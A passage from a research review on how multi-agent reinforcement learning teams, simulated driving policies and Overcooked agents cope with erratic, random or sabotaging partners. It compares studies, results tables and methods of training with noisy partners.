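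Another way to separate the two causes is to add bad agents to an intact team. *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained teams of six and eight marines to beat equal numbers of enemies, then added one, two or three members that stood still, acted at random or tried to make the team lose. The new members could not attack their teammates but could bump into them and disrupt their formation.

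Win rates fell further as the number of extra members rose. The saboteurs that Chen and colleagues trained with their own method did more damage than random or motionless members. Two or three saboteurs hurt the team of six more than the team of eight, which fits the idea that the share of bad agents matters. The original marines still matched the enemy in number, so the saboteurs must have done their damage by obstructing the marines or changing how they behaved.

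### Brief and lasting disturbances

How long an agent misbehaves may matter as much as how it misbehaves. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests ordinary QMIX teams of three to ten units in six StarCraft battles. Its random disturbances hit randomly chosen units at randomly chosen moments. In the five-unit battle that Lin and colleagues also used, these disturbances reduced the win rate to 80%, compared with 3.4% in Lin and colleagues' test, where one unit acted at random for the whole game. The total number of random actions probably differed too, so persistence may not explain the whole gap.

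The study also compared random disturbances with two kinds of sabotage. One targets a single unit at a time, choosing actions that the team's own value estimates rate as harmful. The other, the "Wolfpack" attack, begins with one unit and then turns on the teammates that respond to help it. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Disturbance | Average of six battles | Lowest battle | Highest battle |
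|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Random | 78.6 | 66.4 | 94.8 |
| Sabotage of one unit at a time | 69.6 | 54.0 | 83.0 |
| Wolfpack attack on several units | 39.4 | 10.4 | 84.4 |

These teams fell 20 percentage points on average under random disturbances, compared with 59 under the Wolfpack attack. A researcher who tested only the Wolfpack attack would badly overestimate the danger from occasional mistakes. But in two of the six battles, random disturbances did slightly more damage than sabotage of single units. Those differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, but they show that an attack designed to be harmful isn't always more damaging than random disturbances.

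The frequency of random actions also matters. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test that randomised the opponents' actions instead of the team's. Teams trained with MAPPO won 28% of games when 10% of their opponents' actions were random, and nearly all games when 40% were. Random actions therefore weakened the side that took them, even leaving aside any effect on how the other side behaved.

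### A larger study across 18 tasks

In a 2025 study of robustness and resilience, Li and colleagues compared 34 configurations of three common algorithms on 18 tasks that extend well beyond StarCraft. They trained each configuration on each task from five random starts, producing 3,060 teams. They then tested each team in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times during a disturbance, and 13 times starting from the situation a disturbance had left behind, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

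The tasks come from four simulated environments:

| Environment | Tasks | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic hands that push, stack and catch objects | 6 | 2 |
| Drones that fly to target positions | 6 | 2 in the examples described |
| Traffic lights and lines of cars | 3 | 25 lights, or 7 to 8 cars |
| Voltage control in power networks | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 |

Of the 13 disturbances, six corrupt what agents observe, six change what they do, and one alters the environment, for example by making obstacles larger. The changes to actions, which most closely resemble an erratic teammate, include random actions, "greedy" actions that look worst at that moment, and actions from a policy trained to lower the team's reward in the long run. Each of these kinds affects either every agent or just one.

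A mixture formula sets the strength of these changes:

disturbed policy = ε × disturbing policy + (1 − ε) × normal policy

At each step, a disturbed agent follows the disturbing policy with probability ε and its own policy otherwise. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.1 when they disturbed every agent and to 0.2 when they disturbed only one. The appendix describes one exception, in which a single agent always follows the learned worst-case policy.

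An agent with an ε of 0.2 slips often but is mostly reliable. In an 80-step hand task, it takes about 16 disturbed actions. If each step is independent, these disturbances last an average of 1.25 steps, so the agent usually returns to normal almost at once. Teammates that can handle such brief lapses may still fail with an agent that behaves erratically for a whole episode.

The overall disturbance is also weaker than it first appears when only one agent is disturbed. In a team of two, an ε of 0.2 for one agent disturbs 10% of the team's actions, the same share as an ε of 0.1 for both. In the power network with 38 agents, an ε of 0.2 for one agent disturbs about 0.5% of the team's actions, compared with 10% when every agent has an ε of 0.1. A team could therefore score better with one disturbed agent because fewer of its actions went wrong.

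### Does good cooperation predict robustness?

Li and colleagues found that the teams that cooperated best under normal conditions also did best under mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Across all disturbances, the correlation between severity and the weakening was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

The evidence is less clear for changes to actions, the kind most relevant to erratic agents. The correlation was only 0.37, which could easily have arisen by chance. It rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues left out the algorithm MADDPG, whose teams withstood a single disturbed agent unusually well. A high score in normal conditions may therefore offer some reassurance about occasional slips, but developers should not rely on it for anything worse.

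Li and colleagues found that robustness was less correlated between two settings, small disturbances of every agent and a larger disturbance of one, than within each setting. They describe robustness in the two settings as uncorrelated, but their statistical test does not show this. The test also used 144 correlations, although the twelve disturbances of observations and actions form only 66 distinct pairs, which suggests that they counted many pairs twice. The evidence for a difference is therefore probably weaker than the reported significance level of 5% implies.

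Testing both settings is still sensible. Li and colleagues point to an earlier method whose agents were trained to withstand small disturbances of the whole team but failed when one of them deviated a lot.

Teams can also fail to recover from positions that should be easy. In one example, two drones had to reach a shared target among obstacles, and a disturbance left them close to it. When they started again from there, they accelerated too quickly, overshot and then struggled to hold their position, because their usual approach worked only from further away.

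### The effect of training settings

Li and colleagues tested three algorithms and found that MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with corrupted observations. They think this is because MADDPG adds exploratory noise to agents' actions throughout training, whereas the policies of MAPPO and HAPPO usually become more predictable as training goes on. With MADDPG, every agent therefore has teammates that make small random errors until training ends.

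This explanation is plausible, but the algorithms differ in other ways. If noise were the only reason, adding more should help, at least up to a point. Stronger exploration did improve MAPPO and HAPPO on average, but the effect of extra noise in MADDPG depended on the task, and too much could push a good policy into dangerous situations.

Parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same neural network, reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience on average. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing makes a team more vulnerable because every agent learns alongside copies of its own policy. But sharing also makes it harder for agents with different jobs to specialise, which would lower their scores even without a disturbance. In a simulated four-legged robot with separate agents controlling its joints, the undisturbed score was about 17,300 without sharing and 12,300 with it. Sharing helped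 in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs.

A team's robustness can also keep changing after its normal performance levels off. Li and colleagues therefore saved the version of each team with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, instead of the last version. This raised robustness by 13.6% on average and normal performance by 2.9%. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 34.8%. Both robustness gains would probably be smaller with new kinds of erratic agent, because the researchers used the same measures to choose the versions and settings as they did to report the gains.

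### How far the results apply to large groups

One erratic agent is 20% of the team in a five-unit battle and half of it in a two-agent task. Of the 18 tasks that Li and colleagues used, only the grid of 25 traffic lights and the two larger power networks clearly have enough agents for one to be less than 5% of the team. These tasks come closest to a small erratic minority, but the study's main findings combine them with tasks where one agent makes up much more of the team.

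Under Lanchester's model, a missing fighter should matter less in a larger team. If a team of five is missing one unit, the other four need to be 56% more effective than the enemy, but in a team of fifty, the other 49 need to be only about 4% more effective. However, the model assumes that the remaining units fight as before. If one agent's behaviour can disorganise the rest, adding more agents may not help much, as in the eleven-marine battles with a traitor. No comparable result shows what would happen to a team of fifty with one member acting at random.

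StarCraft is also an unusually harsh test because the opponent exploits weaknesses and a small early disadvantage grows as units die. Voltage control has no enemy, but an error in one part of a power network can affect all the others. In both tasks all the agents share one reward, so none has to choose between helping the group and a safer selfish option. These experiments therefore test whether agents have learned to rely too much on one another, not whether doubts about a few partners would make the others stop trying to cooperate, as in the stag hunt.

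Average scores can hide the failures that matter most. In *Brittle by Design?* (2026), a study of learned coordination in firefighting missions, teams either contained the fire and scored close to 1, or let it escape and scored below zero. An average could therefore look like a moderate result that hardly any mission had produced, and differences between averages mostly reflected how many missions failed. The study changed the fire scenario instead of making an agent erratic, but the same problem arises whenever a team either succeeds or collapses.

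Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme results when they compared training settings, so that a few tasks would not dominate the averages. This is reasonable for finding settings that usually work well, but it also gives rare collapses less weight. A setting that slightly improves most tasks could look good even if it made one team fail completely.

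## Do driving policies trained in orderly traffic cope with erratic drivers?

Driving policies trained in orderly simulated traffic usually crash more often when the other cars behave differently than they did in training, sometimes even when the new traffic is calmer. Unlike in the StarCraft battles, one car is a small part of the traffic and no enemy exploits its mistakes. Most of the driving experiments change half or more of the other cars at once, so they give only indirect evidence about a few erratic drivers.

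### How a simulator fills the road

A simulator that tests a driving policy must also control the surrounding cars. It can replay recordings of real traffic, in which the cars drive as people did but can't respond to the car under test. If that car brakes where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind may hit it. Cars that follow fixed rules do respond, but all in much the same way. The surrounding cars can also use policies learned by imitating recorded drivers or through training by reward.

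*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators typically use simple rules or recordings. Rule-based models reproduce overall traffic patterns but capture poorly how much individual drivers vary and adapt.

The usual rule in driving benchmarks is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which also controlled the traffic in Tang's merging study. It sets each car's acceleration with this formula:

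acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would like to reach, s is the gap to the car ahead and a is the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ, usually 4, keeps the acceleration high until the car is close to v₀. The desired gap, s*, is:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

In this second formula, s₀ is the minimum distance, T is the time gap the driver keeps, Δv is how fast the car is closing on the one ahead, and b is a comfortable braking rate.

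Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s behind another at the same speed, with v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². The desired gap is 16 m, and the car settles about 18 m behind the one ahead. If a third car cuts in 8 m ahead at the same speed, the formula gives an acceleration of −3.2 m/s². The car brakes firmly, and the gap soon opens again.

A simulated driver that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is never distracted, never misjudges a distance, and always responds to the same situation in the same way, without delay. In many simulations, every car also has the same settings and stays in the middle of its lane. This makes IDM traffic easy to predict and easy to exploit by cutting in. But an IDM car responds only to the car directly ahead, so it doesn't open a gap for a driver who is still waiting to move over.

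### Cooperative cars among aggressive drivers

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues made IDM traffic less uniform by changing its settings. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), they defined conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers, who also follow a rule for changing lanes. A driver changes lanes if the move brings a large enough benefit and doesn't force the car behind to brake too hard. Polite drivers also count the effect on others. The desired gaps in the table follow from the IDM formula when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s:

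| Setting | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap to the car ahead | 3 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Minimum distance | 6 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Desired gap at 20 m/s | 66 m | 22 m | 11 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Hardest braking forced on the car behind | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 12 m/s² |
| Weight given to other drivers' benefit | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The aggressive drivers are extreme, since few cars can brake at 12 m/s² even on a dry road.

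The researchers put four cooperative cars on a simulated highway with 18 of these drivers, one of whom had to merge or take an exit. To make room, one cooperative car might have to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it while the others sped up. Each cooperative car's reward combined its own results with those of the vehicles around it.

Valiente and colleagues trained driving policies in eight settings, which paired merging or exiting with conservative, moderate, aggressive or mixed traffic. In mixed traffic, each driver had an equal chance of being any of the three types. They then tested every policy in all eight settings, using an error score that gave two-thirds of the weight to crashes and one-third to lost distance.

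Policies did best in the setting where they had trained, and worst when they had trained among conservative drivers but then drove among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues believe this is because conservative drivers always made room for the merging car, so the cooperative cars learned to rely on them to do it. Among aggressive drivers, the cooperative cars had to make room themselves.

Aggressive traffic was also harder to drive in. In a separate comparison, all five learning methods tested crashed more often among aggressive drivers than among conservative ones. One earlier method crashed in 1.6% of episodes in conservative traffic and 21.3% in aggressive traffic. But this difficulty can't fully explain why the conservatively trained policies failed, because policies trained among aggressive drivers coped better with the same traffic.

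Policies trained in moderate or mixed traffic adapted well to the other settings. In both kinds of traffic, drivers sometimes made room and sometimes didn't, so the cooperative cars had to learn to handle both. The results from moderate traffic suggest that training doesn't need extreme drivers, or even a mix of drivers, as long as the cooperative cars can't rely on everyone to give way.

Valiente and colleagues also found that the advantage of their cooperative cars over selfish ones grew as the other drivers became more aggressive. Difficult drivers therefore don't necessarily make cooperation pointless, provided that the cooperative cars have learned to manage without help.

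However, all the simulated drivers were consistent. An aggressive driver followed its formula as exactly as a conservative one, and none forgot to brake or swerved for no reason. Their settings also came from simulations, not from data on real drivers.

### A self-play policy in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested policies with far more training in a wider range of traffic. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, starts from real scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They scored the scenes on features such as crossing paths, near-collisions and the number of nearby cars, and selected the 1,000 most interactive, including merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. In each scene, the policy under test drives one car and a separate model controls the others.

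One of the policies was trained by self-play, controlling every car in the scene. It was rewarded for reaching a destination and penalized for crashing or leaving the road. It trained for 10^11 steps, each a tenth of a second of driving by one car, which is about 317 years of driving in total.

In the tests, the other cars were copies of this policy, IDM cars, replayed recordings, or cars controlled by SMART, a model that imitates human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a network to drive in many styles by giving it its reward weights as an input, a technique that an earlier system, GigaFlow, had used to vary its training traffic. They used this network to create aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, with the aggressive ones given a smaller penalty for collisions and none for uncomfortable driving. In mixed traffic, each car had one of the three styles.

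The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 scenes in which the car under test caused a collision. It also includes SMART as a driver under test, along with PDM, a rule-based planner that won a driving competition in 2023:

| Other cars | Self-play policy | PDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Aggressive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Mixed styles | 3.1 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
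| Normal | 3.4 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 1.7 | 14.3 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2 | 3.1 | 8.7 |

The self-play policy caused five collisions when driving among copies of itself and 40 when driving among IDM cars. It reached its destination in 97% of scenes with copies and 80% of scenes with IDM cars.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at different points in training and found that more training of the same kind did not steadily reduce collisions with IDM cars. These collisions were about ten times as common as collisions with copies of the policy, which stayed close to zero throughout. The gap was even wider for a second self-play policy, whose reward also covered comfort and lane position.

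Good results among self-play copies are especially weak evidence about real roads because the copies don't drive much like people. They scored 0.64 on a standard measure of realism, the lowest of all the traffic types. IDM scored 0.67, SMART 0.74 and the recordings of real drivers 0.80.

Results in IDM traffic can also be misleading. PDM scored 92 out of 100 on an established benchmark where IDM controls the other cars, mostly in routine situations. In the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, it reached its destination only 25% of the time. Its low collision rates therefore reflect caution more than skill at dealing with other drivers.

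### Unfamiliarity and recklessness

The self-play policy caused over four times as many collisions among orderly IDM cars as among aggressive drivers, and even more among cautious drivers. Recklessness in the other drivers can't explain this pattern. The policy may have done best among aggressive drivers because they were more familiar. Their rewards were the most like its own, since it had trained with a low penalty for collisions and none for discomfort.

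Tang's study found the reverse problem, in which a car trained among rule-based drivers did worse among learned ones. Whether IDM traffic is familiar to a policy therefore depends on the traffic it was trained in.

The clearest evidence that familiarity with the surrounding traffic matters is that the self-play policy caused nine times as many collisions among SMART cars as among its own copies. PDM and SMART caused collisions about equally often in either kind of traffic, so neither kind seems much harder to drive in generally.

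Familiarity doesn't explain all of the results. SMART learned from recordings of people, yet it caused fewer collisions among aggressive drivers than among other SMART cars. Its collision rates in IDM and cautious traffic were much higher, which suggests that slow traffic may be difficult for any driver who wants to get past. The simulator may also add to the difference, because it removes cars once they reach their destinations, and fast drivers probably arrive sooner and leave the road emptier.

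One reason a self-play policy might misjudge IDM cars is that they don't react to another car until it is in front of them. Copies of the policy observe up to 31 nearby cars, so they can slow down for one that is about to pull out. A policy trained only with these copies may rely on other cars to brake, and so pull out too early in front of an IDM car.

Replayed cars do not react to the car under test, much as a badly distracted driver might not. The self-play policy caused collisions in 21% of scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 3% for PDM. Real drivers would not all be this inattentive, but the result shows how much the policy depended on others to react.

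BehaviorBench counts only collisions that the car under test caused, for example by driving into the car ahead or changing lanes into one alongside. Being hit from behind usually doesn't count. This assigns blame fairly but leaves out many of the accidents that an erratic driver would cause, including some that a more defensive policy could have avoided.

### Checking actions before the car takes them

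Both teams also added safety checks to their learned policies. Valiente and colleagues' check simulates the next few steps and rejects any action that would leave too little time before a collision. The car then takes the remaining action that its policy rates highest. With this check, the car crashed in 0.2% of episodes among aggressive drivers, compared with 3.1% for a similar method without one. The two methods also differed in how they learned, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

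Distelzweig and colleagues combined PDM with the self-play policy. PDM first considers 15 ways to continue. If none is acceptable, the system takes the eight actions the self-play policy rates highest, simulates each for a second and chooses the best. This reduced the collision rate from 4.0% to 0.5% in IDM traffic and from 5.9% to 1.7% in cautious traffic. But the car reached its destination in 67% of the IDM scenes instead of 80%.

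The combined system still caused collisions in 14.6% of scenes with replayed traffic. It simulates the other cars as continuing at a constant speed and in the same direction, so a driver who suddenly brakes or swerves would make its predictions wrong. Checks like these can catch many of a policy's mistakes, but they depend on accurate predictions about other drivers.

### Hazardous drivers in different proportions

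Mo, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Study on the Impacts of Hazardous Behaviors on Autonomous Vehicle Collision Rates*, varied the share of dangerous vehicles. They used CARLA, a widely used driving simulator whose built-in program controlled all the cars. The researchers altered some of them to behave in one of five hazardous ways:

| Behaviour | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Speeding | Drives at up to 150% of the limit and follows closely |
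| Impeding | Drives at no more than 50% of the limit |
| Straddling lanes | Drives off-centre and shifts position every 2 to 10 seconds |
| Drunk | Changes speed every 4 to 10 seconds and ran about half of red lights in tests |
| Distracted | Repeats its last steering and pedal commands for 1 to 3 seconds at a time |

The last three are much more like erratic behaviour than the consistent driving of an aggressive IDM car.

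Mo and colleagues tested traffic of 25, 50, 100 and 150 vehicles, with 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of them hazardous. Each of the 20 combinations ran once for five minutes, and new vehicles replaced any that crashed. Collisions became more common as the share of hazardous vehicles or the traffic density increased. When all the vehicles were hazardous, the most collisions came from those that straddled lanes (29) and those with distracted drivers (26), and the fewest came from slow vehicles. With only one short run per combination, small differences between the results could easily be due to chance.

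The low rate for slow vehicles contrasts with BehaviorBench, where cautious traffic was among the hardest for the self-play policy. The simulators and the ways of counting collisions differed, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that the self-play policy's own habits, and not just slow cars, caused its difficulty.

The ordinary cars in CARLA followed fixed rules, so they could not have learned to rely on cooperative partners. The study therefore shows that hazardous drivers cause accidents, but not whether training in orderly traffic makes a policy worse at avoiding accidents.

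It also leaves out the small shares of hazardous vehicles that matter most here. Mo and colleagues considered tests below 20% unnecessary because traffic with no hazardous vehicles ran for two hours without a collision, but this shows only that the ordinary cars were safe with one another. A share of 2% should produce about a ninth as many collisions as a share of 20% if two cars can collide whenever at least one is hazardous, and about a hundredth as many if both must be.

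### Changing a few cars or all of them

None of these experiments tested a trained policy in mostly familiar traffic with only a few erratic drivers. Tang replaced half of the rule-based cars. Valiente and colleagues usually changed the style of all 18 drivers at once, and even their mixed traffic had six aggressive drivers on average. BehaviorBench changed every car except the one being tested.

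We could estimate the effect of a few unfamiliar cars by assuming that the harm is proportional to their share of traffic. BehaviorBench's mixed traffic offers a rough test of this assumption. The self-play policy's collision rate was 3.1% in mixed traffic, close to the 3.4% average of its rates in aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. SMART's rate was 11.1% in mixed traffic, compared with an average of 7.8%, so mixing the styles seems to have made the traffic harder for SMART than a simple average would suggest.

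If the self-play policy's collision rate rose in proportion to the share of its copies replaced by IDM cars, replacing 5% of them would raise it from 0.5% to only about 0.7%. The true figure could be higher. In BehaviorBench's tests with unfamiliar traffic, only one car at a time uses the policy, whereas on a road with 49 trained cars and one erratic driver, one car's bad reaction could spread to the others. The figure could also be lower, because familiar cars might slow down and make room for a car in trouble.

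BehaviorBench already lets users choose what fraction of the cars follow IDM or replay recordings. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.7% would take about 30,000 scenes in each condition. The simulator could run that many in a few minutes at the 1.7 million steps per second that Distelzweig and colleagues report for training.

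## Does adding random noise to training partners help?

The simplest way to stop a learner from relying on orderly partners is to make those partners act at random some of the time during training. This usually helps agents work with unfamiliar partners, although newer methods help more. But the noise gives them almost no practice with a partner that stays erratic, because the random actions rarely occur many times in a row.

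### The E3T method

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, call their version of this idea E3T. The learner trains with a partner that mixes two policies:

partner's policy = ε × random policy + (1 − ε) × learner's own policy

In E3T, the partner picks a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise acts as the learner would in its place. The partner improves along with the learner, so E3T doesn't need to train a population of partners first. Training took 1.9 hours, compared with 0.5 hours for plain self-play and 17.9 hours for the slowest population method that Yan and colleagues tested. E3T also has a small network that predicts the partner's next action from the partner's last five moves and passes the prediction to the learner.

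The usual test is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for 20 points. Self-play agents often fail when a partner does something slightly unusual. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down an onion after a human player left plates on several counters.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of this comes from unfamiliar situations. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more that began each episode in a situation taken from games between different agents. The second group still trained only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to learn one another's conventions, but their average score with one another was 140 in a kitchen called Counter Circuit, compared with 59 for the first group. In Forced Coordination, where a counter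 separates the cooks and each needs the other, the second group averaged 193 and the first 138. Random steps can also lead agents into unfamiliar situations, but they are a cruder way to do it.

Random actions also make a partner's timing unreliable. If a partner always clears a doorway in four steps, the learner can walk through on the fifth without checking. With ε at 0.3, the partner follows its policy for all four steps only 24% of the time, so the learner does better to check that the doorway is clear.

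### Results in Overcooked

Yan and colleagues tested their method, E3T, with a "human proxy", a policy trained to imitate recorded human players. The proxy often stands still, which makes it the closest thing to an erratic partner in these tests. With this proxy, E3T averaged 114 points over five kitchens, compared with 66 for self-play and 90 for the best population method. E3T also did better than that population method in 600 rounds with 20 real people.

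Noise accounts for only part of the improvement. When Yan and colleagues added prediction and noise to self-play separately, prediction helped in all five kitchens and noise helped in four. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the best noise level (ε) was zero.

Yan and colleagues tried noise levels (ε) from 0.1 to 0.9 in a kitchen called Coordination Ring. As ε increased, scores rose and then fell, peaking at 0.3 with other AI partners and 0.5 with the human proxy. They suggest that the proxy's idleness leaves less to coordinate. The right amount of noise therefore depends on both the task and the partner, and a designer may not know the partner in advance.

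Yan and colleagues also prove that when the partner turns out to be orderly, noisy training reduces the reward by at most 4αε/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest reward for one step and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. With a common γ of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, this limit is 4,000α. But the total discounted reward cannot exceed α/(1 − γ), or 100α, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 0.0025.

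### Later comparisons

Newer studies mostly find that E3T beats self-play but falls well short of the best methods. The table gives results from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which paired agents from separate training runs of the same method. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with saved versions of several self-play agents. State blocking, the study's own method, trains an agent with partners that have learned to avoid particular situations and so do the task in other ways.

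| Task | Self-play | E3T | Fictitious co-play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 38 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 98 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 165 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 105 | 140 | 160 |
| Four agents, four destinations | 77 | 131 | 236 | 957 |

State blocking also adds random actions to its partners. When Kang and colleagues removed the specially trained partners and kept the random actions, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, the same as E3T's. Noise may still help when combined with other methods, but it contributed little by itself in that kitchen.

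These numbers depend heavily on the details of training. Self-play agents scored 10 with one another in Forced Coordination here, but 138 in Gessler and colleagues' study. Kang and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 throughout, while Yan and colleagues adjusted it for each kitchen.

E3T scored lower than fictitious co-play when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, report 55 points for E3T and 142 for fictitious co-play in an open kitchen, and 28 and 48 in a ring-shaped one. A partner's random moves may be harder to learn from when many of them happen out of sight.

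The most favourable recent result comes from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which used longer games with two recipes. E3T averaged 549 points, while three other methods scored between 313 and 374. The study's own method scored 606, but its lead over E3T is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Noise can also make learning too hard. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents in a huge variety of kitchens, then added E3T's noise with ε at 0.5. The average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The paper suggests that combining noisy partners with changing kitchens requires larger networks and longer training.

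Apart from the human proxy, the partners in these tests were unfamiliar but mostly purposeful, so the results are much better evidence about clashing habits than about erratic behaviour.

### Learning to help an imperfect partner

A training partner can also be imperfect in a consistent way. Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes (2021), in *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments*, changed the video game Space Invaders so that two players share one score. They saved agents at several skill levels, then trained a "helper" to get the best joint score with one of them, whose policy stayed fixed.

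A partner of medium skill scored 1,134 with a copy of itself, 963 with an expert, and 2,434 with its helper. The expert may have done badly with this weaker partner because it had learned to play with an equally skilled one.

Helpers trained with weaker or stronger partners also did well, scoring 2,294 and 2,204 with the medium-skill agent. But they adapted less well to a partner with a different style, which preferred to stay close to the other player. The medium-skill agent's helper scored 1,227 with that partner, while two copies of the partner scored 1,111 together and a helper trained with it scored 1,932. In a test with ten people, teams averaged 1,547 with the medium-skill agent's helper and 545 with the expert.

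These partners were weak or had unusual preferences, but none acted at random. The experiment still suggests that a learner can gain a lot from training with partners whose flaws persist. E3T's partner has no persistent flaws, because it has the same chance of acting competently at every step.

### Ten random steps in a row

If each step is random with probability 0.1, the chance that ten given steps are all random is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The table shows how often this would happen in 30 million steps of training, the amount that Kang and colleagues used:

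| ε | Average length of a random run | Chance that ten given steps are all random | Expected number in 30 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 steps | 1 in 10 billion | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 steps | 1 in 170,000 | 177 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 in 1,024 | 29,000 |

With ε at 0.5, the learner gets some practice with ten-step runs. But a fifty-step run, which is an eighth of a typical 400-step Overcooked game, has about a one in 10^15 chance of occurring.

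A stalled partner is even rarer. Overcooked has six actions, one of which is to stay put. With ε at 0.1, a partner that should be moving will stand still for ten steps in a row about once in 6 × 10^17 tries. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) includes a test in which the partner has stopped playing and the learner should deliver the soup itself. The learner can tell that its partner has stopped only by remembering earlier steps.

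Training with noise at each step gives the learner no reason to use its memory in this way. The partner will follow its policy at the next step with probability 1 − ε, however many mistakes it has just made. The learner is therefore right to wait for the partner to recover during training, but it may also keep waiting for a partner that never recovers.

Suppose instead that 2% of partners act at random for a whole episode, while the rest act at random in 10% of their steps. At any given step, a persistently random partner is then ten times as likely as another partner to make an odd move. After one such move, the chance that the partner is persistently random rises from 2% to 17%. After two in a row it is 67%, and after three it is 95%. A learner that trains with these partners can benefit from changing its plans after two or three odd moves in a row.

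### Noise per step, per episode and per agent

The same amount of noise can therefore teach different things depending on how the designer distributes it. In each row of this table, a learner has ten partners, and a tenth of their actions are random:

| When the designer draws the noise | Which partners act at random | Episodes with a partner that is random throughout |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, for each partner | All ten, in a tenth of their steps | Practically none |
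| Once per episode, for the whole group | All ten, in one episode out of ten | 10% |
| Once per episode, for a single partner | One, at every step | 100% |

Adding noise to individual steps prepares the learner for occasional slips by its partners. Making the whole group random at once exposes it to persistent misbehaviour, but leaves nobody to cooperate with. Only making one partner in ten random lets the learner practise avoiding a bad partner while still working with the good ones, which is the skill it needs when a small minority is erratic.

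The designer should make a different partner erratic each time, or the learner may learn to distrust one particular teammate. Some episodes should have no erratic partner, so that the learner also practises with an orderly group. Li and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their study of Byzantine agents. They choose one agent to be faulty for the whole of each episode and don't tell the others which it is. Their faulty agent learns to do harm, but a designer could use a random one instead.

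None of these studies compares the three methods directly. But adding noise at each step may not be enough, given the earlier finding that robustness to slight noise in every agent does not carry over to one agent that deviates badly.

### When noise teaches an agent to work alone

As in the stag hunt, too much noise can make cooperation a bad choice. Suppose that a joint plan earns 20 points if the partner makes five correct moves in a row, and nothing otherwise, while working alone earns 8. If every random move is wrong, the joint plan earns 11.8 points on average when ε is 0.1, but only 3.4 when ε is 0.3. In the second case, the learner will work alone and treat its partner as a moving obstacle, and it may keep doing so when it later meets a competent partner.

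Noise didn't help in Forced Coordination, where the learner can't work alone. Yan and colleagues suggest that such a learner may rarely earn any reward and so have little to learn from.

An experiment in *OvercookedV2* shows that a random partner is sometimes ideal for training. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, and the second player has to guess the animal. Self-play agents learned only the bulbs that their own partners used. An agent trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random saw every bulb, and it scored perfectly with everyone. But this works only because every button reveals the animal to the second player.

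In most tasks, the training partner must act sensibly at least some of the time. Yan and colleagues tested a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and only certain combinations pay well. Agents trained with completely random partners failed to coordinate, but those whose partners acted randomly 99% of the time (ε = 0.99) reached the best possible score. So little competent play was enough because of the game's payoffs. Column 1 pays with two different rows, so it is the best choice against a random row player. But a row player facing random columns does slightly better with one of the other rows, where near misses also pay a little. If the column player chooses deliberately even 1% of the time, the rows that match column 1 become the better choice.

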